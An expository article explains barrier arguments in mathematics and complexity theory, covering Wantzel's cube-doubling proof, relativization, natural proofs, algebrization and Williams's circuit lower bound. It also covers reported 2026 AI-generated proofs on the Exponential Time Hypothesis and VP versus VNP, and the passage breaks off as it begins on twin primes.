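# Barrier Arguments: How Researchers Show That a Method Cannot Solve a Problem

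## What a barrier argument is and what it proves

A barrier argument is an argument that no method in a stated class can solve a stated problem. It leaves open whether a method outside that class can. Mathematicians have made such arguments about prime numbers and fluid flow, and physicists have made them about which theories of nature can exist. The term is most common in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. The central open question in that field, known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Kolokolova (2016), in *Complexity Barriers as Independence*, uses "barriers" for results showing that current techniques cannot, in a precise mathematical sense, settle the field's main questions. A barrier argument proved as a theorem is called a barrier result.

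Researchers have also tried to use barrier arguments to rule out approaches to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much research defines alignment more narrowly, as an AI system behaving as intended, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

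### The four parts

A complete barrier argument has four parts. The *problem* is the result somebody wants, such as a proof of a conjecture, a geometric construction or a correct answer from data. The *method class* is the set of methods the argument covers. These methods have a *shared property*, usually a limit on what they use or a kind of information they ignore. The *countermodel* is a situation, often artificial, in which everything the methods rely on holds but the conclusion they are meant to reach is false.

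A single countermodel, in which a list of facts F holds but the conclusion C fails, shows that no method relying only on F can establish C. If such a method did establish C, its reasoning would work wherever F holds, so C would hold in the countermodel too. The argument covers every method of this kind, including those nobody has invented yet, so researchers don't need to examine them one at a time.

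A small example from arithmetic has all four parts. If a number n is prime, then n divides aⁿ − a for every whole number a. Suppose a primality test checks only this divisibility. The number 561 passes for every a, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Any test that uses only this divisibility and accepts every prime will therefore accept 561 too. Trial division quickly shows that 561 is not prime, because it checks whether smaller numbers divide 561, which is information the test doesn't use.

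A countermodel also gives some guidance about where to look next. The mathematician Terence Tao built one, which he calls an obstruction, by altering the equations of fluid flow. He explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao* that any proof that real fluids stay smooth must use some feature of the true equation that his altered one lacks.

The weak point of a barrier argument is usually the assumption that researchers' methods have the shared property. If those methods draw on something outside F, even in a way that is easy to miss, the theorem is still true but does not apply to them.

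### Doubling the cube

Greek geometers tried to construct the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube, using a compass and an unmarked straightedge. If the given cube has side 1, the new side must be the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The problem stayed open for over 2,000 years, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that these tools cannot construct this length, as Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* recounts.

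The proof turns drawing into algebra. Start with a segment of length 1 and put coordinates on the plane. The straightedge draws lines, which have equations of the form ax + by + c = 0. The compass draws circles, with equations of the form x² + y² + ax + by + c = 0. New points appear only where two of these curves cross:

- Where two lines cross, finding the coordinates takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
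- Where a line crosses a circle, one has to solve a quadratic equation, which brings in at most a new square root.
- Where two circles cross, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves the equation of a line, so the work is the same as for a line and a circle.

Every construction, however long, therefore yields lengths built from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots.

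Algebraic degree measures how complicated such lengths can get. The degree of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root. The square root of 2 has degree 2, since it solves x² − 2 = 0 but no equation of degree 1 with rational coefficients. If a system of numbers is closed under arithmetic, adding the square root of one of its numbers either changes nothing, because the root was already there, or doubles the system's dimension. For example, describing a + b√2 takes two rational numbers, a and b, while describing a rational number takes one. Starting from the rational numbers, k doublings give a system of dimension 2ᵏ, and by a standard theorem of algebra, the degree of every number in that system divides 2ᵏ. So a compass and straightedge produce only lengths of degree 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

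The cube root of 2 is a root of x³ − 2. If this cubic factored into lower-degree polynomials with rational coefficients, one factor would be linear, so the cubic would have a rational root. The only possible rational roots are 1, −1, 2 and −2, where the cubic equals −1, −3, 6 and −10. None of these values is zero, so the cube root of 2 has degree 3, which is not a power of 2.

The countermodel is a plane that contains only the points whose coordinates are both constructible numbers. The lecture notes *Ruler and Compass Constructions* credit Richard Dedekind with the observation that Euclid's constructions do not need a continuous plane. Wendell Strong explored the idea in 1898 and called this plane "quadratic space". It is the smallest space in which Euclid's constructions are possible. It contains every point where lines and circles drawn in it cross, but no segment whose length is the cube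 root of 2. A compass-and-straightedge construction for doubling the cube would have to work in this plane too and produce a segment of that length, so no such construction exists.

Now put two marks on the straightedge, a distance 1 apart. Draw an equilateral triangle ABC with side 1, extend AB past B by 1 to D, and extend BC and DC beyond C. Keeping the ruler on A, slide it until the nearer mark lies on the extension of DC, at G, and the farther mark lies on the extension of BC. The distance x = AG then satisfies (x + 2)(x³ − 2) = 0, whose only positive solution is the cube root of 2. This one step solves a cubic equation that lines and circles could not solve.

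The Greeks knew how to double the cube with other tools. In the fourth century BC, Archytas found a solution using the intersection of three curved surfaces. The required length can be constructed, but not with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

### Impossibility, failure and pessimism

An impossibility theorem is stronger than a barrier argument because it proves that no method of any kind can reach the goal. In 1735 a mayor asked Leonhard Euler whether a walker in Königsberg could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once and return home. Each visit to a piece of land uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so every piece of land would need an even number of bridges. In Königsberg each had an odd number, so no such walk exists, and no method of planning could find one. Noson Yanofsky, in American Scientist (2016), works through an even older example, the proof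 that no ratio of whole numbers equals the square root of 2.

Wantzel's proof about doubling the cube is either an impossibility theorem or a barrier result, depending on how one states the goal. It is an impossibility theorem if the goal is to double the cube *with compass and straightedge*, and a barrier result if the goal is to obtain the required length by any means. Much of the confusion about claims that something "cannot be done" arises because it is unclear whether a restriction is part of the goal or applies only to the means.

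A long record of failure is much weaker evidence than either kind of theorem. For about two thousand years, geometers failed both to double the cube and to construct a regular 17-sided polygon with compass and straightedge. The two records of failure looked much alike until Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that the polygon could be constructed with those tools and Pierre Wantzel proved that the cube could not be doubled with them.

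Experts sometimes say that current techniques have reached their limit. This can be a good judgement without being a barrier argument. Paul Erdős asked how few different distances N points in a plane can have between them. When the lower bound was roughly N to the power 0.864, the computer scientist William Gasarch heard people say that current techniques could go no further, as he recalled in *Other fields of math don't prove barrier results- why do we?* (2017). Guth and Katz (2010), in *On the Erdős distinct distance problem in the plane*, then raised the bound to a constant times N/log N, which settles the exponent. They built on an existing reformulation of the problem and added two new ideas, both using polynomials to control points where lines meet. So the pessimists seem to have been right that the problem needed something new. But their claim, as Gasarch reports it, could not be proved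 because it did not define "current techniques".

### Conditional barriers and evasion

Some barrier results, called conditional barriers, depend on an unproved assumption. For instance, one of the best-known barriers around P versus NP holds only if certain cryptographic tools are secure. If the assumption is false, the argument no longer rules out anything. Conversely, if a method in the class covered by the barrier solved the problem, that would refute the assumption. Confidence in a conditional barrier should therefore be no higher than confidence in its assumption.

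Researchers evade a barrier by solving the problem, or part of it, with a step outside the method class. Using a marked ruler, for example, evades Wantzel's barrier without contradicting his theorem. Researchers often prove a barrier in order to find a way to evade it. Kolokolova contrasts a pessimistic reading, that barriers show the questions are intrinsically hard, with an optimistic one, that eliminating a class of techniques gives researchers a direction in which to search. The optimistic reading seems closer to what the theorems support, because a barrier result limits what one class of methods can do and does not establish how hard the problem is for other methods.

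### Why complexity theorists prove them

In a 2017 post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Gasarch mainly discussed a difference between fields. Complexity theorists write papers proving that certain techniques cannot settle P versus NP. He did not think number theorists had written such papers about Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved, or about Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Complexity theorists also get excited when a proof evades a known barrier, but he had not seen the same excitement over the new techniques used on the Erdős problem.

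Readers replied with famous negative results, such as the theorem that no general formula using roots solves fifth-degree equations. Gasarch answered with a stricter criterion, which required an open statement that people believe is true and a proof that certain techniques will not establish it. The fifth-degree equation and doubling the cube with compass and straightedge both fail this test because the formula and the construction people wanted do not exist. He also doubted one example from logic because he suspected that the limits of the old technique had become clear only after the theorem was proved.

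The best example in the thread comes from set theory. Two players take turns forever, each choosing an element of a fixed set, and a rule decides which infinite sequences of choices win for the first player. The Borel determinacy theorem holds that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the winning sequences form a Borel set, roughly a set built up from simple pieces in a controlled way. In 1971, while this was still open, Harvey Friedman showed that Zermelo set theory could not prove it. Zermelo set theory is an older system of axioms that lacks the axiom of replacement, a principle for building very large sets. Friedman's countermodel was a mathematical universe in which all the Zermelo axioms hold but determinacy fails. Donald Martin proved the theorem in 1975 from the stronger standard axioms. The case fits Gasarch's criterion closely, except that the thread does not establish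 how widely set theorists believed the statement in 1971.

Two more examples came from number theory. One commenter named the parity problem, which Quanta Magazine (2020) describes as the lack of an all-purpose way to tell whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. This problem obstructs proofs of Goldbach's conjecture, so it is an example of what Gasarch said he had never seen, a barrier result about Goldbach, in his earlier post *But seriously now folks- what do you make of barrier results?* (2010). Another commenter pointed to the Polymath project, an online collaboration on gaps between primes. It showed that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, lowered this bound to 6 under an unproved conjecture, and proved that its method cannot lower the bound below 6.

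Gasarch then narrowed his claim. He wrote that other fields have some barrier results, but researchers there don't dwell on them, hold workshops about them, or try each new barrier on every other open problem.

One reader suggested an unflattering explanation, that positive results are hard and people need papers to graduate and get jobs. Gasarch had considered something similar in 2010, when he asked whether the field was in a rut. He leaned against it, because complexity theorists were still producing plenty of other work and barrier results are themselves hard to prove. His suggestions in 2017 included the difficulty of P versus NP and the field's closeness to logic. A commenter doubted that difficulty was the reason, since the first substantial progress on the twin prime conjecture had taken centuries. Others pointed to habit, since complexity theorists spend their careers proving that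 limited kinds of computation cannot do certain tasks, and they see a proof technique as one more limited kind of computation.

All of this is informal opinion from blog comments, and nobody in the thread counted papers. A commenter on the 2010 post probably explained the most by pointing out that someone must formalize a set of methods before anyone can state precisely that those methods fail, let alone prove it. Complexity theorists work with formal models of computation, so they often already have a definition. The good examples from other fields have one too. Friedman had a list of axioms, and Wantzel had fixed rules for using a compass and a straightedge.

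## Why known proof techniques cannot settle P versus NP

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm always decides it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the converse holds. Nobody knows, but most complexity theorists expect that it does not.

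Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of a problem in NP. The input is a formula that joins true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Such a choice is called a certificate. It is quick to check but may not be quick to find, since n variables allow 2ⁿ choices. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would also give one for every other problem in NP.

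A "no" answer may have no short certificate. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could check its length. Researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter trip exists, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

A single fast algorithm for SAT would prove P = NP, but a proof of P ≠ NP must exclude every polynomial-time algorithm for it, however strange. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a deliberately silly example, an algorithm that looks for a group of mutually connected points in a network by computing a list of numbers from the network and comparing the entries at prime positions. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP must rule it out along with infinitely many others.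 A commenter replied that having to exclude infinitely many algorithms is not in itself an obstacle, since the short, classic proof that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt does the same.

### Relativization

The halting proof uses a technique called diagonalization. Given a list of all programs, one can build a new program D that, on input i, simulates program i on that same input and gives the opposite answer. D therefore differs from every program on the list. If D also cuts off each simulation after a set time, it solves a problem that no program with a much shorter time limit can solve. Theorists used this method to prove that some problems outside P can be solved in exponential time.

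This reasoning needs only two facts: a string can encode a program, and one program can simulate another with little extra computation. Both remain true if every program can query the same oracle, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether a given string is in a set A. Theorists write Pᴬ and NPᴬ for the versions of P and NP in which programs can query an oracle for A. A proof relativizes if it still works for every choice of oracle.

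*Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) constructs one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ.

For the first oracle, the lecture notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 28* use the set A of true quantified formulas, such as "for every x there is a y that makes this formula true". Membership in A can be decided with a polynomial amount of memory, so A is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with that much memory. Every other problem in PSPACE can be translated quickly into a question about A. A computer with polynomial memory and no oracle can solve any problem in NPᴬ by trying the possible certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory, and working out the oracle's answers itself. Every problem in NPᴬ is therefore in PSPACE, so a polynomial-time program with the oracle can solve it by translating it into a quantified formula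 and asking a single question. Hence Pᴬ = NPᴬ.

For the second oracle, B, the problem is to decide whether B contains any string of length n. Such a string is a certificate, so the problem is in NPᴮ. To keep it out of Pᴮ, we build B by going through the polynomial-time programs one at a time. For each program, we choose a length n at which no earlier step queried or added a string, large enough that the program cannot query all 2ⁿ strings of that length. We run the program and answer "no" to every query about those strings. If it outputs that B contains a string of length n, we leave them all out. If it outputs that B contains none, we add one that it did not query. The program is wrong in both cases, so Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

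The two oracles, A and B, are the countermodels for this barrier. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, which is false. A relativizing proof of P = NP would also prove that Pᴮ = NPᴮ, which is false too. So no relativizing proof can settle the question. According to the lecture notes, a proof that settles it cannot treat simulation as a black box and has to establish something about what goes on inside the computation. Such a proof can still use relativizing steps, as long as at least one step does not relativize.

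This barrier result needs no unproved assumption. In 1975 it also covered essentially every technique that complexity theorists had.

### How IP = PSPACE evaded the first barrier

Around 1990, researchers proved a theorem about interactive proofs using a step that does not relativize. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and access to random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The class IP contains the problems for which an honest prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is "yes", while any dishonest prover has at most a small chance of convincing it when the answer is "no". The theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that these are exactly the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Theorists already knew of an oracle for which this equality fails, so no relativizing proof could have established it.

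The new step, arithmetization, turns a logical formula into a polynomial. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the polynomial gives the same answers as the formula. It also has values at other numbers, where the formula is undefined, and the verifier can use these values to catch a lie.

Suppose a prover claims to know how many choices of x and y make "x OR y" true. The correct number is three. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, say 101.

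1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x that results from adding up the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The honest answer is x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, as claimed.
2. A liar who claims that the number is four must send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0, so the liar escapes with a chance of 1 in 101. If the verifier picks 5, the liar now has to defend the value 11, when the true value is 6.
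4. The same procedure removes y. At the end the verifier puts its random numbers into x + y − xy and computes the result without help.

More variables require more rounds, and a larger prime keeps the risk small. Adi Shamir extended the method from counting to formulas with "for every" and "there is", so it covers all of PSPACE.

In the last step, the verifier needs the formula to evaluate its polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. An oracle only indicates whether a string of bits belongs to a set, with no formula to convert into a polynomial, so the proof fails when an oracle is added. The proof of IP = PSPACE therefore avoids the relativization barrier, but it leaves P versus NP open.

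### Natural proofs

Another way around the oracle barrier is to study circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into one output bit, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit handles a single input length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Every polynomial-time algorithm has an equivalent circuit family of polynomial size, so if SAT has no such family, then P ≠ NP.

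In the 1980s researchers proved strong lower bounds for weak circuits. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, showed that circuits with a fixed number of layers need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). Progress toward general circuits then stalled. A commenter on Gasarch's post *Other fields of math don't prove barrier results* recalled ten years without progress after early optimism, and suspected that people began using the word "barrier" only when they asked why.

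The parity proof fixes some inputs at 0 or 1 and leaves the other k free. For a suitable k, every small circuit with few layers becomes constant under some choice of fixed inputs. Parity is never constant while k inputs are free, because flipping a free input always flips the answer. This property distinguishes parity from every function that a small circuit with few layers can compute.

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the known circuit lower bounds rested on properties with common features. They described them in terms of a function's truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. A proof is natural if it uses a property that meets three conditions:

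- *Constructivity*: an algorithm can tell from the truth table whether a function has the property, in time polynomial in 2ⁿ.
- *Largeness*: a random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−cn), for some constant c.
- *Usefulness*: no function with polynomial-size circuits has the property.

The property in the parity proof is constructive because each input is 0, 1 or free, which leaves only 3ⁿ cases to check. It is large because a random function is very unlikely to be constant on any sizeable block of inputs. But it is useful only against shallow circuits. Razborov and Rudich found that a natural property useful against all polynomial-size circuits would break cryptography.

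They relied on pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers use to make predictable computation look like chance. A secret key of m bits picks one function from a family. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. To anyone without it, the outputs should look like coin flips. A natural property would defeat this disguise:

1. Take a pseudorandom family with m-bit keys, and let the input length n be a small power of m.
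2. Once somebody fixes the key, the function has a polynomial-size circuit. By usefulness, it lacks the property.
3. By largeness, a truly random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−cn).
4. By constructivity, an attacker who reads all 2ⁿ outputs can test for the property in time 2^(dn), for some constant d.
5. The attacker answers "random" whenever the test succeeds. This never happens with a pseudorandom function and sometimes happens with a random one, so the attacker can tell them apart.

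The attack takes exponential time in n, but n is small compared with the key length m. The argument therefore needs more than ordinary security. It assumes that, for some constant ε > 0, there are pseudorandom functions with polynomial-size circuits that no attacking circuit of size up to 2^(m^ε) can distinguish from random functions, even with an advantage as small as 2^(−m^ε). If n grows as a smaller power of m than m^ε, the attack falls within these limits and contradicts the assumption. Assuming pseudorandom generators of similar strength is enough. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and they exist if, for example, factoring large numbers is hard enough.

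The natural proofs barrier depends on the unproven assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, an attacker could quickly find a key that fits the observed outputs, so pseudorandom functions would not exist. Someone who seriously doubts that P ≠ NP therefore has little reason to trust the barrier.

The countermodel for the natural proofs barrier is the pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute but passes every efficient test for randomness. A proof can get past this barrier only by using a property that is rare or hard to recognize. Diagonalization does this because it constructs one specific function that differs from every program on a list, and a random function is unlikely to resemble it.

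### Algebrization

By the 2000s theorists had combined diagonalization, which avoids the natural proofs barrier, with arithmetization, which avoids the relativization barrier, in proofs that avoided both. One such proof shows that some problem in the class PP has no circuits of linear size. Problems in PP involve deciding whether more than half of all possible certificates are valid. It was reasonable to hope that the same combination would eventually work for NP.

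In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetization could not settle P versus NP. They strengthened the oracle so that arithmetization would work with it. An oracle for a set A can be treated as a function that gives 1 for bit strings in A and 0 for all others. Aaronson and Wigderson defined an extension of A as a low-degree polynomial that agrees with this function on all n-bit strings and also takes values at other points over a finite field. To test a theorem of the form "every problem in C is in D", they gave the programs for C the oracle A and the programs for D both A and the extension. If the theorem holds for every A and every extension, it algebrizes. For a theorem that C is *not* contained in D, the programs for C get the extension and those for D get only A.

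IP = PSPACE algebrizes. With an ordinary oracle, the verifier cannot complete the last step because it cannot evaluate a polynomial at its random numbers. The oracle's polynomial extension supplies those values. The proof goes beyond black-box answers only by extending logic to polynomials, and this stronger oracle already includes that step.

Aaronson and Wigderson then built countermodels for both answers to P versus NP. To make the classes equal, they again used a set that captures all of PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can also compute a suitable extension of that set, by adding up its terms one at a time, so the extension gives NP no advantage. To make the classes differ, they again hid strings for a program to find. If the program evaluates the extension at polynomially many points and gets 0 every time, it still can't rule out a hidden string, because some low-degree polynomial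 is 0 at all those points and at every bit string except one, where it is 1.

The algebrization barrier does not depend on any unproved assumption, but its definition is awkward. The definition covers statements that one complexity class does or does not contain another, and it is unclear how to extend it to more complicated statements, or whether several algebrizing steps could together yield a conclusion that does not algebrize. Later work tried to fix these problems by replacing the strengthened oracles with a list of axioms.

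### Williams's lower bound

In 2010 Ryan Williams announced a proof that avoids all three barriers. It shows that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, has no polynomial-size ACC0 circuits (often called ACC circuits). Williams's slides, *Algorithms as Lower Bounds*, define these as circuits with a fixed number of layers and AND, OR, NOT and MODm gates, each of which can take any number of inputs. A MODm gate outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s among its inputs is divisible by a fixed number m.

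This was an advance even though NEXP is enormous and ACC0 circuits are weak. Williams's *ACC Circuit Lower Bounds* notes in its abstract that theorists previously could not even rule out that three-layer, polynomial-size circuits made only of MOD6 gates could solve every problem in a class that contains NEXP.

Williams's proof, which is by contradiction, reduces the lower bound to designing an algorithm that decides whether any input makes a given ACC0 circuit output 1. Trying every n-bit input takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the algorithm needs to be only slightly faster. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) presents the proof from the point of view of someone trying to discover it.

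Assume that polynomial-size ACC0 circuits can solve every problem in NEXP. Diagonalization gives a problem L whose certificates take about 2ⁿ steps to check, and no other choice of certificates makes checking noticeably faster. Each instance of L can be translated into a SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ clauses. The formula is too long to write down quickly, but a small circuit can compute any single clause from its number. If the formula is satisfiable, the assumption implies that a small ACC0 circuit W describes one of its satisfying assignments by outputting the value of variable j when given j.

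W is a very short certificate. To check that it satisfies every clause, we build another ACC0 circuit that takes a clause number i and outputs 1 if W's values violate clause i. W is correct exactly when no input makes this circuit output 1. An algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search can confirm that in noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This contradicts the choice of L, so the assumption is false.

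Williams also had to supply the algorithm. He used an earlier theorem to rewrite an ACC0 circuit as a count of the true terms on a moderately long list, followed by a rule that turns the count into 0 or 1. Computing the counts for all inputs together takes less time than evaluating the circuit separately on each input.

Aaronson discussed the three barriers in a comment under his blog post *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating*. He thought that one could construct oracles, including the strengthened kind with an extension, for which the theorem is false. The proof therefore neither relativizes nor algebrizes. This is because its algorithm rewrites the gates of a circuit, which it could not do if some gates were black boxes. Aaronson also pointed out that nobody had a good candidate for a pseudorandom function that ACC0 circuits can compute, so it is unclear whether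 the natural proofs barrier exists for ACC0. If it does, the proof avoids it because the proof ultimately rests on diagonalization.

Cody Murray and Williams later replaced NEXP with the much smaller class NQP, as *Progress on the Frontier* (2018) explains. Checking a solution to a problem in NQP may take quasi-polynomial time, which is 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. NQP is far closer to NP than NEXP is, but the result still applies only to restricted circuits.

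### From direct attacks to indirect programmes

The barriers led some researchers away from direct attacks on SAT. Williams looks for lower bounds by designing algorithms. Ketan Mulmuley leads geometric complexity theory, which translates a related question about polynomials into geometry and symmetry. Other researchers turned the natural-proofs argument into a tool for learning. If a natural lower bound for a class of circuits supplies an efficient test that separates easy functions from random ones, they can use that test to build algorithms that learn the easy functions from examples.

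Vyas and Williams (2024), in *On Oracles and Algorithmic Methods for Proving Lower Bounds*, studied a search problem that links these lines of work. In this problem, Missing-String, the task is to find a string that is not on a given list. If the list contains the truth tables of all functions with small circuits, then a missing string is the truth table of a function without one. Efficient methods for finding missing strings therefore give circuit lower bounds. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) uses the same problem to study the limits of known methods. If every procedure for finding a missing string has to read too much of the list, there is an oracle for which the desired lower bound fails. In earlier papers, researchers had to construct each such oracle by hand.

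Another approach, from logic, is to study which formal systems can prove circuit lower bounds at all. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) contrasts this approach with the study of barriers. Razborov, for instance, proved unconditionally that certain very weak proof systems have no efficient proof of any superpolynomial circuit lower bound. These systems are far weaker than ordinary mathematics, but the class of methods the result covers is precisely defined.

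### Do the barriers discourage work or claim too much?

In *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?* (2009), Richard Lipton wrote that results of the form "you cannot solve problem X by method Y" matter only sometimes, and that he did not know whether natural proofs were a real obstacle. A related worry is that the barriers give researchers a respectable reason to stop trying. Aaronson joked in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought* that one could define complexity theory as the study of sophisticated "justifications for failure".

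After 1975, theorists studying relativization produced many oracle results and often took a pair of conflicting oracles as a sign that a problem was beyond known techniques. Some looked for open problems without conflicting oracles, hoping these would be easier. Then the proof that IP = PSPACE settled a problem that had conflicting oracles. An oracle limits how programs may obtain information, so the difference between Pᴮ and NPᴮ reflects the number of strings a program can ask about and gives no evidence about how hard SAT is.

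The barriers can also sound broader than they are. Fortnow writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that relativization shows simulation and diagonalization "will not work" for P versus NP. This is true of those tools used alone, but Williams's theorem needs diagonalization, as did the earlier bound for PP. The definitions also raise difficulties. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* says it is unclear what relativization implies for circuits with few layers. The "natural property" inside a given proof can also be hard to find, or to separate from the argument that a hard function has it.

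The best reply is that researchers used the barriers to choose their techniques. They used arithmetization to get past the relativization barrier and diagonalization to get past the natural proofs barrier, and Williams's algorithm used the internal structure of circuits. The barrier theorems are therefore useful when researchers read them narrowly, as a list of steps that cannot be enough on their own. Some researchers may still have given up because of them, but that would be hard to measure.

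Barriers are also useful for checking claimed proofs. In October 2025, readers of an online forum discussed *A Homological Proof of P != NP*, which uses topology to argue that P and NP differ. One commenter dismissed it because it seemed not to mention the natural proofs barrier. Another questioned whether that barrier applied, since the paper did not argue through circuits. A proof can be correct without mentioning a barrier, so a better test is to give the machines in the argument an oracle that makes P equal NP, then recheck each step. If every step still seems to hold, the argument would also prove that P and NP differ with that oracle, which is false, so at least one step must be wrong. Mihalis Yannakakis once answered claimed proofs of P = NP in a similar way, by ruling out a whole class of linear programs for the travelling salesman problem.

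### AI-produced results of 2026

In June 2026, Fortnow wrote that he saw no "viable approach" to P versus NP and did not expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. He also advised against attempting one in Lean, the proof-checking language, because complexity theory is messy to formalize. He could not get an AI system to produce a complete Lean proof of even an elementary fact about P. Within six months, AI companies had published Lean proofs of two major claims in complexity theory, though neither settles P versus NP.

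The first claim concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that counts all satisfying choices in subexponential time and polynomial memory. That is still slower than polynomial time, so it does not show that P = NP. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but that bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

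Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, agreed to lead an independent review with Williams. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they stressed their participation was not a certification. According to the newsletter *Another AI Breakthrough*, Williams thought computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP.

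Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not by itself remove the natural-proofs barrier. The barrier requires only problems that take time 2^(m^ε) on inputs of length m, for some ε > 0 that may be very small. Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT takes much longer, roughly 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. An algorithm could therefore be fast enough to refute the hypothesis and still leave problems as hard as the barrier requires.

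The other claim is much closer to a lower bound for P versus NP. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of the question, in which circuits add and multiply numbers. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that small circuits can compute, and VNP contains VP and corresponds to NP. The test case is the permanent of a table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables the two formulas also differ only in their signs, but mathematicians know fast methods only for the determinant. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuits compute the permanent, which would mean that VP ≠ VNP.

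On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of this conjecture by an internal Claude model, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares their bounds. Anthropic's paper shows that, for an n-by-n table, a circuit needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates, for some constant c. This equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), which keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ gates of the best known circuits. They hold in all number systems except those where 1 + 1 = 0, in which the permanent and the determinant are the same.

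After a first look, Aaronson thought both proofs compress the computation in some difficult way and then finish with diagonalization, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. He did not yet know how they get past an algebraic form of relativization, but he expected there to be an explanation. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, although Mulmuley's programme in that field had aimed to prove a direct consequence of the result.

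The new proofs do not refute any of the three barriers, which concern Boolean computation. Years earlier, in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, Aaronson had complained that complexity theorists had no comparable explanation for their failure to prove lower bounds for the permanent. They had often assumed by analogy that an algebraic natural-proofs barrier existed, but they had not established one.

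Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked it. Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that it means what the paper says. That leaves much less room for error than an unchecked proof would, and Aaronson already treats the result as established.

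Experts disagree about how much the result helps with P versus NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of *New Scientist*'s coverage, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge considered the work far beyond earlier techniques but thought its range of application needed more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the claims about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96 after the proofs about the permanent. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon but would not guess when. According to Eurasia Review, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved in early December 2026.

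## Why sieves cannot find twin primes, and what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to use

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Number theorists have tried to prove it mainly with sieves, which start from a set of whole numbers and remove those divisible by small primes. Sieves have come close to a proof, and a barrier called the parity problem explains why they get no further. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard calls the parity problem "the main obstruction" to the conjecture in Nautilus' *In Mathematics, It Often Takes a Good Map to Find Answers*.

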